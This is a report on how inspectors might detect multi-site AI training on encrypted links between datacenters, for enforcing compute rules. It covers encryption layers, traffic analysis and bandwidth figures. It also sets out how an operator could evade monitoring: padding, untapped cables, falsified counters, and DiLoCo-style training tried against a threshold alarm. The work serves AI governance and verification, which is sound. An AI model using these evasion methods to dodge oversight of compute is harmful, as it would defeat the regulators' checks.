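# Telling distributed training apart from other traffic on encrypted links between AI datacenters

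## Pooled training and the other traffic between AI sites

Pooled training means training one AI model on accelerators at two or more sites at once. Accelerators are specialised chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, that perform AI computations. A site is one datacenter or campus whose accelerators share a fast internal network, and a link is the fiber capacity that joins two sites. Developers pool sites mainly because a single site runs short of electricity. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the largest training runs of the time well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Few locations can supply that much power.

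Pooled training matters for regulation because many proposals for governing AI are based on the size of a computing cluster. A very large site is hard to hide, since it needs a heavy grid connection and shows up in satellite images. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, discusses a proposed international agreement that would require owners to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Some laws instead count the arithmetic operations that go into a model. The EU AI Act attaches duties to general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers who go above 10^26. Spreading a training run over several smaller sites doesn't change that total, but an authority that finds large runs by looking for large buildings may miss it.

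If a rule caps the size of a single site, the operator, meaning the party that runs the sites and has to comply, can keep every site under the cap and connect them by fiber. One remedy is a capacity cap, a limit on how much data a link can carry for any purpose. But AI sites exchange data for many ordinary reasons, and a capacity cap tight enough to prevent pooled training could also restrict that traffic. A use-based rule is appealing because it would forbid only the traffic of pooled training and leave commercial traffic alone.

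A use-based rule works only if an inspector checking compliance can tell pooled training from other traffic. Operators encrypt what they send between sites, for good commercial reasons, so the inspector has to judge from how much data passes, when, and between which machines. Kryś and colleagues think that data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a training run split among several cloud providers, though they expect this to be hard unless the providers share information. How useful these signs are depends on what pooled training has to send and what else uses the same fiber.

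### Why copies of a model must exchange gradients

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text. The text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes through a stack of layers, which predict the next token. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good.

In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers and measure how wrong the predictions were. They then work backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, a list that gives, for each weight, how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly. Finally, they move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version, the new weights are w − r·g, where w is the old weights, g is the gradient and r is a small number called the learning rate. A large run repeats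 this step a great many times.

A single chip would take too long to process the training data, so operators spread each batch over thousands of them. Mark Russinovich, Microsoft Azure's chief technology officer, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that each GPU computes on its own slice of the data and shares the result with all the others, and then they all update the model together. If one part of the process is slow, the rest sit idle.

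The same logic holds between sites, which must share their results to train a single model. Sites A and B, for example, start with identical weights w, and each computes a gradient from its half of the batch, g_A at A and g_B at B. If they exchange gradients, both can compute the average, (g_A + g_B)/2, which is the gradient one site would have found from the whole batch. Both then make the same update, so their copies stay identical. If they exchange nothing, A moves to w − r·g_A and B moves to w − r·g_B, and from the next step onwards they compute gradients for different models. After thousands of steps, the operator has two models, each trained on half the data, instead of one trained on all of it.

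Sites that train one model together must exchange data over the link. An operator can shrink this exchange, delay it or change its form, but without it the sites are doing separate runs. The exchange is called synchronization traffic, and it consists of the gradients, weights or weight changes that sites send each other to keep their copies of the model in step. Its volume depends mainly on the size of the model and how often the sites synchronize, and much less on the number of chips. The chips at each site can first average their gradients over the internal network, so each site needs to send only one gradient, whether it has a thousand accelerators or a hundred thousand.

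### Splitting the data or splitting the model

In the example, each site held a complete copy of the model and worked on different text, which engineers call a data-parallel split. Google used this method for Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models. According to its technical report, *Gemini* (2023), engineers divided the model itself among the chips inside a "superpod", a block of TPUs with very fast internal connections, and ran data-parallel copies across superpods. They did this because splitting individual layers among chips requires constant exchanges during each training step. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts these joint operations at millions per step, so that even tens of meters of extra cable cause a measurable delay. That makes them impractical between cities, whereas a data-parallel copy can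 finish its whole gradient before it needs anything from elsewhere.

The other way to divide a run between sites is a pipeline split, which cuts the model into successive groups of layers. Site A might hold layers 1 to 40 and site B layers 41 to 80. A runs the text through its layers and sends B the activations, the intermediate numbers that layer 40 passes to layer 41. B completes the prediction, measures the error, works back through its own layers and returns the gradients of those activations, which A needs to finish the backward pass. Each site then updates only its own layers. No weights cross the link, and the traffic grows with the amount of text processed rather than the size of the model. Data for every batch has to cross the link once in each direction before its step can end, so either the sites wait or the operator runs several batches at once.

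A pipeline split is most useful when a model does not fit into one participant's memory. A campus with tens of thousands of accelerators seldom has that problem, which is a reason to expect data-parallel splits between large sites. A run can also combine the two. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* describes a framework in which well-equipped participants each hold a full copy of the model, while those with fewer resources form groups that each split one copy into a pipeline and compress the activations they exchange. One link in such a run could carry weight changes and another activations, so an inspector who knew only one of the patterns could overlook the other.

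In low-communication training, best known from the DiLoCo family of methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes to the weights. When H, the number of local steps between synchronizations, is large, the sites need far less capacity between them. Kryś and colleagues put the reduction at up to a factor of 500. In 2025 they left open whether similar reductions were possible for pipeline splits, a question that researchers studying heterogeneous participants have since taken up.

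### What else uses the fiber

Synchronization traffic shares its route with transfers that have nothing to do with pooling, and with a few that come uncomfortably close.

- Requests from users travel to the site that runs the model, and the answers travel back. Running a finished model in this way is called inference. Text is small; images, audio and video are much larger.
- During inference a language model keeps intermediate results for every token of the conversation, so that the chips need not reprocess the whole text for each new word. This store is the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of numbers in it). Some operators let one group of chips process the question and another produce the answer, and then the cache has to move from one group to the other. Usually the two groups are in the same building, but they need not be.
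- Replication copies stored data to another site for backup, availability or speed. The data may be customers' files, logs, or the text and video from which the operator trains its models.
- Checkpoints are saved copies of a training job's progress, from which the job can restart after a failure. Clockwork.io, a vendor of fault-tolerance software, recalls in *Clockwork.io Raises $31M* (2026) that Meta reported an unexpected interruption about every three hours while it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. Operators with that experience save often, and a careful one keeps some copies at another site.
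- When a model is finished, the operator copies its weights to each site that will serve it to users, and does so again with every new version.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, can put the attempts on one group of chips and the training on another. New weights go out to the chips that make the attempts, and the attempts come back.

A general-purpose cloud company adds websites, e-mail and business software to all this.

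Half of the items in the list are or can be model weights. The same file can go to a second site to be stored as a backup, to serve customers, or to be averaged into a copy that the site is training itself. These uses differ only after the file arrives. So even without encryption, an inspector who read every byte of one such transfer might be unable to tell its purpose, and would have to look at the traffic before and after it and in the other direction.

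The definition of pooled training also excludes some cases in which two sites contribute to one model. If site A trains a model for a month, then sends the checkpoint to site B and turns to other work while B continues, the two sites never train the model at the same time. The operator gains convenience but no extra computing power at any moment, and computing power is what a cap on site size is meant to limit.

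How much these kinds of traffic mix depends on how an operator builds its network. Google separates some of them inside its sites. In Google Cloud's description of the design for its newest training chips, the Virgo network carries traffic between accelerators, while the Jupiter network gives access to storage and to the company's worldwide network. If operators kept the same separation on the fiber between sites, an inspector would have a much easier task, since a cable that carried only accelerator traffic would already be suspicious. Microsoft has gone part of the way. It links its newest AI sites through a dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), which Data Center Frontier describes as built for AI work and not shared with general cloud use. That excludes e-mail and website traffic, but training isn't all that remains. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) presents the AI WAN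 as a way to move many workloads flexibly among sites, and its examples are pre-training (the long first phase, on raw text), fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic data, only some of which involve pooling.

### Who trains across sites

Google has the longest public record of pooled training. For Gemini Ultra, in 2023, it combined superpods in multiple datacenters and found its network good enough for ordinary synchronous training, in which all copies of the model exchange gradients at every step. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) described a larger run, also synchronous and data-parallel, over several pods of 8,960 TPUs each in multiple datacenters. Hardware failures interrupted that run several times an hour. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports a "goodput" of 93 percent for the run, compared with 97 percent for Gemini 1.0 at a smaller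 scale.

Goodput is the share of a system's normal training speed that remains after failures and recoveries. If a long link slows every step, the normal speed already includes that loss, so 93 percent goodput shows that the run was reliable but not how much distance slowed it. Google has also not published how far apart the datacenters were. Two buildings on one campus with a common fast network would count as a single site under a size cap, so training across them would not be pooled training. However, Google's mention of its "inter-cluster" network for Gemini Ultra suggests that the network extended beyond a single cluster.

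For OpenAI, the evidence is a remark about GPT-4.5 by Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect. Lockwood's notes on the model, *GPT 4.5*, quote him as saying that the computing power it needed was not available in one cluster: "We had to go to multicluster training". Kryś and colleagues count GPT-4.5 among the models trained across datacenters, and add that the distances are not public. A cluster is a group of machines, however, so Tootoonchian could also have meant training across neighbouring buildings. OpenAI's other publications don't settle the matter. Its account of a new network protocol names supercomputers in Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater sites as places where it trains frontier models, but each could host a separate run. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* goes further, stating that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already carrying out plans to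 spread large training runs over several campuses.

Microsoft has been the most explicit about the purpose of its links between sites. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected a new site in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (about 1,130 km) away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. The company reports 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for the network, but that figure probably counts every strand in a cable separately, so it indicates capacity more than distance covered. Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, described "a network of sites supporting that one job", but Microsoft did not name any model trained this way in the announcement. Russinovich said that nobody had really run into the problem of training across regions yet, because of a lack of scale. This seems to conflict with Google's account of Gemini Ultra, unless he meant much longer distances.

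Light takes about 5.6 milliseconds to travel through 1,130 km of optical fiber, so a message and its reply take at least 11 milliseconds. That delay is far too long for operations that recur millions of times within a training step. A data-parallel run that exchanges gradients once per step can tolerate it if each step lasts a second or more and the link has enough bandwidth.

The widest link with a published figure is commercial. In July 2026 the network-equipment firm DriveNets (2026) announced that it had connected two datacenters of the AI computing provider WhiteFiber, 52 miles (84 km) apart, at 111.2 terabits per second with a latency of 0.9 milliseconds. The latency is plausible if it measures a round trip, which takes about 0.84 milliseconds over 84 km of fiber. The rest is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the word "supercluster" in the announcement overstates what was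 tested. Engineers compared the performance between racks in one building with the performance between a rack at each site. DriveNets names no training run that uses the link. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* cautions that a fast connection between two large clusters does not by itself make them behave as one machine, because delay, congestion and lost packets remain.

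At the other extreme, Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a model of 12 billion parameters (another word for weights) across four regions of the United States over 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation of eight datacenters, data-parallel training needed 198 gigabits per second and the new method 0.84. In experiments with Google's Gemma 4 models, the new method's average benchmark score was 64.1 percent, against 64.4 for conventional training. Frontier models are much larger than 12 billion parameters, so the run shows only that the method works at a modest scale. Kryś and colleagues describe how two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, trained models of about 10 billion parameters over longer distances, using GPUs on different continents and ordinary internet connections.

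Those start-up runs are a somewhat different case. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised" for training in which a community contributes the machines and nobody is in central charge, and "distributed" for training in which one party coordinates several locations. A cap on site size is mainly a problem for distributed training, where the operator already owns the accelerators. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that decentralised training has grown about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible at frontier scale, but judges it unlikely that its developers will gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade. Epoch AI is much more optimistic about a single rich operator. Its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run, with sites joined by 4,800 km of fiber, that would perform 5×10^28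 operations in about 100 days, though Epoch AI doubts that the particular power plants in the example will have that much spare power. Google Cloud claims that it can already connect more than a million of its newest TPUs across several sites into one training cluster.

The WhiteFiber link could carry more than 20,000 times the bandwidth available to Google's four-region run. The comparison is rough, because it sets a link's capacity against what one run on a fairly small model had available. Still, it rules out policing links by looking for pooled training only on unusually high-capacity fiber. The run's five gigabits per second is little more than one percent of a single 400-gigabit connection, which is standard equipment inside a modern datacenter.

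## What an inspector can see on an encrypted link

Encryption hides the content of a message. How much else it hides depends on where in the network the operator applies it. Networks work in layers, and each layer wraps the data it receives from the one above. The operating system cuts a program's message into packets and puts the sender's and receiver's internet addresses on each one. The network card then wraps each packet in an Ethernet frame, which has its own hardware addresses, and optical equipment turns the frames into light. Encryption at one layer hides everything inside that layer's wrapping but leaves the wrapping readable.

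The lower the network layer at which an operator encrypts, the less an outsider can see. Operators can encrypt at several layers at once, and a tap on the fiber (a device that copies or measures what passes through a cable) then shows only what the lowest encrypted layer leaves exposed.

### From TLS down to the optical equipment

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the encryption behind secure websites and most chatbots. It encrypts data between two programs before the data is split into packets, so anyone along the path can still read the internet addresses at both ends and time each packet. They can also estimate the size of the data, because encryption barely changes it. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) gives the relation as size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C, where C is a small constant, so a 40-gigabyte file is still about 40 gigabytes after encryption.

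An IPsec tunnel hides more. A gateway at the edge of one site encrypts whole packets, including their addresses, and puts them inside new packets addressed to a gateway at the edge of the other site. Traffic among ten thousand machines then looks like traffic between two. The total volume and timing stay visible unless the operator also uses padding, which is filler that disguises how much real data is passing.

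IPsec has long allowed gateways to pad packets and send dummy ones, but this wastes capacity because each outer packet carries only one inner packet. *RFC 9347* (Hopps) specifies a more efficient method. The gateway sends fixed-size packets at a constant rate, splits and combines inner packets to fill them, and normally adds padding only when it has nothing to send. The packet rate is the chosen bandwidth divided by the packet size, so a 400-gigabit-per-second tunnel with 1,500-byte packets sends about 33 million packets per second. An inspector would count 4.3 petabytes a day whether the sites were training a model or idle.

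The method is optional, and Hopps allows the constant-rate mode only where the user fully controls the path, since it would otherwise crowd out other people's traffic. An operator with its own fiber between two sites meets that condition and loses little by filling unused capacity, though it would need gateways that can do this at hundreds of gigabits per second. On shared networks, a second mode slows down when the network is congested. An outsider can see the rate change but normally can't learn anything about the operator's own traffic from it, because the change reflects congestion on the path.

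MACsec encrypts Ethernet frames between two neighbouring switches or routers. IEEE 802.1, the working group responsible for the standard, acknowledges in draft text from 2020 that an observer can still see hardware addresses, frame sizes and transmission times. On a link between sites, the hardware addresses usually belong to the routers at the two ends, so they reveal very little. The group has since added an optional privacy feature, described in *802.1AEdk*, which packs frames together with padding to hide their original sizes and addresses. *MAC Privacy protection* (Seaman, 2022) describes two ways of using it. "Privacy frames" hide the addresses and can pad each frame, while a "privacy channel" sends units of fixed size at regular intervals, much like the constant-rate IPsec tunnel.

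Seaman, who chaired the group's security work, expected customers to use the feature mostly on fixed links with guaranteed bandwidth, which is a fair description of fiber between AI sites. He also wrote in his slides that there is no need to hide that the protection is in use, so an inspector might be able to tell that an operator is padding without knowing what the padding covers. *MAC Privacy Linux*, from the US government laboratory PNNL, already implements the feature for Linux.

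### Does optical encryption keep the line full?

The lowest-layer option is to encrypt inside the optical transport equipment. Electronic Design's *Securing the Optical Layer with OTN Encryption* describes the optical transport network (OTN) as the standard way to carry traffic at 100 gigabits per second and above over metropolitan and long-distance fiber. The equipment maps packets into a transport stream, and *A protocol for Optical Data Unit service encryption* (2015) proposes encrypting that whole stream instead of each packet separately.

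If the stream always runs at full rate, someone tapping the link can't measure even the traffic volume. Adva Network Security comes close to claiming this in *Can you afford to operate your optical network without Layer 1 encryption* (2024), which states that Layer 1 encryption conceals all metadata and that an eavesdropper learns nothing about communication patterns. But Adva sells optical encryption, and the paper doesn't explain what the line carries when nobody is sending.

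ITU's *Flexible OTN (FlexO) Common Elements* (2024) describes an optional scheme that encrypts the payload area of each optical frame. The markers that receivers use to find the start of a frame stay readable, as does the overhead that the equipment uses for its own management. The document does not specify whether the payload area holds filler when there is no traffic.

Optical encryption very probably hides how much traffic a link carries. Optical frames have a fixed layout, and long-distance equipment sends them continuously to keep the receiver synchronised, so the payload area has to be filled even when there is no data to send. Ethernet also fills the gaps between its own frames with idle symbols. Without optical encryption, an inspector tapping the line can tell idle symbols from data and add up the volume, but encryption at the optical layer makes both look like random bits. This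 is an inference from how the equipment works, supported by a vendor's claim, and no standard cited here confirms it. An inspector could test a particular product by recording the output of an encrypted line when it is empty and again when it is loaded, then comparing the two recordings.

Even when a line is always full, an inspector can see how many wavelengths of light the operator has switched on and the data rate of each one. Together, these give an upper limit on the traffic.

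### Three places to measure

An inspector can tap the fiber outside the encryptor, collect data inside the operator's network, or rely on totals the operator reports.

The outside tap is hardest for the operator to falsify. A passive optical splitter diverts part of the light to the inspector's instrument, and it contains no software that anyone could alter. However, the operator decides what goes through the fiber. It can add padding or send the traffic of pooled training through an untapped cable. It might also use properties of the light that the inspector isn't measuring, since a sender can encode extra information in polarization or phase on a fiber that officially uses only brightness (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). A second splitter that gives the operator the same light to measure would guard against misreporting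 by the inspector.

An inspector can see much more inside the datacenter than on the link. Cankaya and colleagues describe a typical datacenter, where a packet reaches the boundary router encrypted, a gateway inside removes the transport encryption, and the packet often continues in readable form. They propose a device just behind that gateway that would record all traffic and give the inspector only hashed records of it. Each side would use splitters to check the other's components, so no processor would need to be trusted by both sides. The design still requires physical monitoring to make sure that no other cable leaves the building. Nobody has built it yet. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single connection at the edge of a datacenter typically runs at 100 gigabits per second. The team argues that specialised hardware has already reached that speed for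 parts of the job.

Flow records are a less intrusive source of evidence from inside the network. Each one lists a transfer's origin, destination, start time, duration and size, but not its content. Routers can write these records before the traffic enters a tunnel, when the addresses still belong to individual machines. That may be enough to work out which machines are working on the same job. But the operator's equipment writes the records, and an administrator can filter or edit them before the inspector gets a copy.

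Traffic counters reported by the operator are the weakest evidence. Every router port keeps running totals of the bytes it has sent and received. An operator could easily share these totals, but they show only volume, at whatever interval the operator chooses to report, and the operator could change any figure. Totals from the two ends of a link should agree, but agreement proves little when one company runs both ends. If a telecoms carrier runs the optical equipment, its counts would be more independent.

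In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate the task of checking an operator's declared uses of computing power from that of making sure there are no undeclared uses. Counters help mainly with the first. For the second, they propose, among other tools, a network tap vetted by both parties, though theirs would read traffic between chips. They expect such devices to be vulnerable to circumvention until there has been substantial further research.

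The inspector can also compare the three sources. Suppose flow records for one day list 300 terabytes between two sites, but a tap on an unpadded tunnel counts 1,000 terabytes. Headers and retransmissions can't explain a gap of 700 terabytes, so the records must be incomplete. However, if the operator runs a constant-rate tunnel at 400 gigabits per second, the tap counts about 4,300 terabytes every day, and any flow records that total less than that are consistent with the tap.

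Even with better data about machines, an inspector still has to work out what they are doing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a similar problem in finding AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks, on office computers. The test covered 12 agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads. Two rules based only on how a program behaves and connects flagged every ordinary program that behaved like an agent. The paper's own detector also checked which remote service a program was talking to, and it flagged none of those ordinary programs. The test ran on a single workstation, but the difficulty is general. Between AI sites, both ends of a link belong to the same operator, so an address helps only if the inspector knows what the machine behind it does.

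### Traffic analysis of chatbots

Researchers have repeatedly shown that encrypted traffic reveals much about how people use language models. McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They recorded only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted pieces in each answer, and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations.

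The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 100 percent when a classifier can pick out every target conversation without a false alarm. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 percent. The paper's text gives this threshold as 98 percent, but only 13 models in its results table reach that. Sizes contributed most to the scores. For Mistral Large, for example, the same type of classifier scored 100 percent using sizes alone and 64 percent using timing alone.

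Microsoft researchers also estimated that, for 17 models, a classifier could catch 5 to 20 percent of the targets with no false alarms if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic. Microsoft's public summary, *Whisper Leak* (2025), cautions that these figures are projections from limited test data. Even if the test had included all 11,716 unrelated questions and produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper would wrongly flag two or three of every 10,000 conversations and have at most a 20 percent chance of catching the one real target.

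Light padding reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. Adding filler of random length to each piece lowered the score for one model from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Inserting fake packets had a similar effect on another model and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have since introduced protections, and Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its Azure service too small to matter in practice. A fully padded tunnel sends fixed-size packets at a constant rate and leaves no pattern to analyse, so the modest effect of random filler is a poor guide to how an inspector would fare against full padding.

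In a later benchmark, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to infer more than the topic, including which model was answering, what type of prompt it had received, and what task a team of AI agents was carrying out. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of 10 language models, for a total of 60,000 sessions. Using only the time, size and direction of each packet, a classifier identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy, against 10 percent for guessing.

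The team then found that the most useful features were bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets in the same direction. The number, size, duration and spacing of bursts gave 94.2 percent on their own, compared with 95.7 percent for all features together and 30.2 percent for total volume and direction. The researchers also ran teams of AI agents on ten kinds of task and could usually tell the task from the traffic.

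Accuracy fell when conditions changed. Rewording the prompts cut accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2 to 69.5 percent. For the agent teams, the accuracy of a classifier trained on one way of organising the team fell from 83 to 52 percent when the team used another. The task was also easier than the title suggests: the models ran on the researchers' own server, the classifier chose from a fixed list of models it had already seen, and the observer knew where each session began and ended.

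### From one session to a whole link

That last assumption usually fails between sites. An IPsec tunnel or MACsec merges all sessions into one stream, so an observer can't tell which session a packet belongs to. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a 100-gigabit link can carry about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes, roughly the size of one streamed piece of an answer, every 10 milliseconds. In the benchmark, a model typically sent a packet every 19 to 52 milliseconds. A single session would send at most one packet in that time, and filling the link would take roughly one to three million simultaneous sessions.

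When many sessions share a link, their individual patterns average out. For a million independent sessions, the random variation in total traffic is about one part in a thousand, because the variation grows with the square root of the number of sessions while the total grows in proportion to the number itself. The slow rise and fall of demand over the day remains visible. If TLS is the only protection, addresses and port numbers still separate the connections, and the single-session methods could work on a busy link, given enough computing power. Even then, a gateway may bundle many users' requests into one connection.

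Merging is much less effective at hiding large transfers. If synchronization traffic takes half of a link's capacity for several seconds, it shows up in the total regardless of chatbot traffic, unless the operator pads the link. The chatbot studies overstate what an inspector could learn about any one user on a merged link, and they don't cover the transfers that matter most for pooled training. Packet sizes were useful in *Whisper Leak* because they vary when a chatbot sends its answer a few characters at a time. A bulk transfer fills nearly every packet to the maximum, whether it carries gradients or a backup, so an inspector would learn more from total volume and timing.

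The inspector has no complete list of workloads to choose from, because an operator can run kinds of work that no classifier has seen. The operator can also change its traffic once it knows what the inspector is looking for. Neither study included an operator who was trying to pass one kind of work off as another.

The table lists what a tap outside the encryptor can read when each layer is the lowest one that the operator encrypts.

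| Lowest encrypted layer | Volume | Timing | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS | Yes, for each connection | Yes, for each packet | Internet addresses of the machines or gateways that hold the connection |
| IPsec tunnel without padding | Yes, for the tunnel as a whole | Yes, for the merged stream | The two gateways |
| IPsec tunnel with fixed packet size and constant rate | No, only the rate the operator has set | No | The two gateways |
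| MACsec | Yes, for each frame | Yes, for each frame | Hardware addresses, usually of the routers at the two ends |
| MACsec with a privacy channel | No, only the channel's rate | No | The two devices that run the channel |
| Optical transport | Probably not, only the capacity switched on | Probably not | The two ends of the fiber |

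## How much data each kind of traffic moves

An inspector can count the bytes crossing an encrypted link if the operator doesn't pad the traffic. That count would be enough to identify pooled training if it moved far more data than anything else that AI sites send each other. Engineers give link speeds in bits per second and file sizes in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so one gigabyte per second (GB/s) equals 8 gigabits per second (Gbps). A thousand Gbps make a terabit per second (Tbps).

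### Synchronization traffic

When two sites share a data-parallel run, each sends the other one number per weight every time they synchronize. Suppose the model has N weights, each number takes up b bytes, and the sites train for H steps of T seconds between exchanges. Each site then sends, on average,

R = N·b / (H·T)

bytes per second, and receives as much. The number of accelerators doesn't appear in the formula. A larger site could finish each step sooner, which would lower T, but it could also take more text per step and leave T where it was.

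Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, use the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients is 1.342 terabytes. They assume a training step takes on the order of 10 seconds. If the sites synchronize at every step (H = 1), each sends 134 GB/s (1.07 Tbps), or 11.6 petabytes a day. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure is about twice as high because they count both what a node sends and what it receives.

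Low-communication training divides this rate by H. At H = 100, the same model needs 10.7 Gbps in each direction. The operator can also round each value from 16 bits to 4 before sending it, which cuts the rate to 2.7 Gbps, about 1/400 of the original.

Rounding to 4 bits barely increases a model's error, but rounding to fewer bits increases it sharply. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with different levels of rounding while simulating frequent hardware failures. Compared with 16 bits, the model's error on held-out text rose by 0.09 percent at 4 bits, 32 percent at 2 bits and 83 percent at 1 bit. They add that more advanced compression might do better, so 4 bits is a sensible assumption today but may not hold later.

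With more than two sites, the rate also depends on how they combine their results. In a common method, the ring all-reduce, each site passes partial sums to its neighbour until every site has the total. The formula then gains a factor of 2(M−1)/M, where M is the number of sites. This factor is 1 for two sites and 1.75 for eight, and it always stays below 2.

Douillard's figures of 198 Gbps for conventional training and 0.84 Gbps for low-communication training across eight datacenters assume a model of only 5 billion parameters, one-second steps, and a link fast enough to keep the chips computing 95 percent of the time. The lower figure also assumes 4-bit values. With five-second steps, the bandwidth required in the same simulation falls to 40 and 0.17 Gbps. For eight sites and one-second steps, the formula gives 140 Gbps for conventional training, which matches the simulation if the chips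 compute only 75 percent of the time. The extra capacity up to 198 Gbps reduces the time they spend waiting.

The formula therefore gives an average, and the link may need to be much faster than that. At H = 100 and 10-second steps, the sites have 1,000 seconds between exchanges. If they stop training for one minute to swap 1.342 terabytes, they need 179 Gbps during that minute and nothing the rest of the time. They can also send the weights in pieces while training continues, which keeps the rate low and steady. An inspector who looks only at daily totals would see little difference between the two methods.

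In a pipeline split, the sites exchange activations. Each token has one activation for every unit of the model's width, so a model with a width of 16,384 sends about 32 kilobytes per token from one site to the next, and the backward pass returns the same amount. If the run processes a million tokens per second, the link carries about 262 Gbps in each direction.

Whether a pipeline or a data-parallel split sends less data depends on how many tokens the run processes per step. For a 671-billion-parameter model of that width, the two send equal amounts at 41 million tokens per step (N divided by the width), assuming the data-parallel sites exchange gradients every step. With smaller batches, the pipeline sends less. Against a data-parallel run at H = 100, however, the break-even point falls to about 410,000 tokens per step. On 100,000 accelerators, that is about four tokens per accelerator every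 ten seconds, which is less than any serious run would process. Unless the operator compresses the activations heavily, a pipeline between large sites will be much more conspicuous than low-communication training.

### An experiment with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured training and inference traffic on real machines, to find out whether a bandwidth limit between small groups of chips could block training while allowing inference. They did the work through a mentoring programme, the Supervised Program in Alignment Research, under Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.

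The cluster had two nodes (servers) in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs. A single 100 Gbps Ethernet connection joined them. A monitoring program on each node reported the network counters every 15 seconds, and the charts mostly show five-minute averages.

The training tests fine-tuned two models across all four GPUs. One was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, trained for 400 steps on web text. The other was a small, 3.7-billion-parameter version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its weights for each token. The inference tests ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on text questions, Stable Diffusion XL on image requests, and a third model that produced five-second videos.

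Training sent about 1 GB/s between the nodes in one comparison and 2 to 3 GB/s in another. Text inference averaged about 10 KB/s, or about 1/100,000 of the lower training rate, with brief spikes when requests arrived. Image generation came closest to training, with peaks of about 700 KB/s at one request every two seconds. The video model sent less than image generation because the chips worked longer on each clip.

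Two features of the set-up made the gap wider than it would be between sites. The training software spread the weights of one model across all four GPUs, so the nodes had to exchange weights as well as gradients in every step. Two sites that each held a full copy would exchange only gradients. The text model ran on a single node, so chips on different nodes never worked together on an answer, and the 10 kilobytes per second were presumably requests, answers and housekeeping traffic.

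Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a threshold of 1 megabyte per second, with an additional alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. They also consider using the threshold as a hard limit on the connection. At that rate, a single exchange of an 8-billion-parameter model, which takes up 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, would last almost four and a half hours. For the 671-billion-parameter model, it would last more than 15 days.

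The limit would also hinder some legitimate work. A node has to load the model before it can answer questions, and loading alone exceeded the threshold in the experiment. A 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per weight would take about 39 hours to load at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing infrequent bursts, or having a server that the inspector trusts check the weights before passing them on.

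They then tried to evade their own alarm with DiLoCo. Each node trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own, with exchanges set to happen every 500 local steps. Total traffic between nodes fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and the constant 2 GB/s stream became occasional spikes of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s with no traffic between them. The alarm still went off, since the spikes were at least 150 times the threshold. At 16 gigabytes per copy of the weights, 100 gigabytes is only about six copies, so the run probably contained just a few exchanges. The run shows that an exchange stands out on an otherwise quiet link, but it gives little evidence about links that also carry other traffic.

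The report acknowledges several limits. Its tests used four GPUs, far fewer than a production system, and most of the models were small enough to run on one or two chips. The tests left out systems that reuse or move the KV cache. They also left out reinforcement learning and training that changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, both of which need less synchronization than ordinary pre-training. The monitor ran on the operator's own machines, so the operator could have falsified its readings. It took a reading every 15 seconds, so it could also miss a short burst, though the hourly alarm would catch a large enough one. The two researchers are fairly confident in their conclusions and less so in the details.

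### Why the gap shrinks between whole sites

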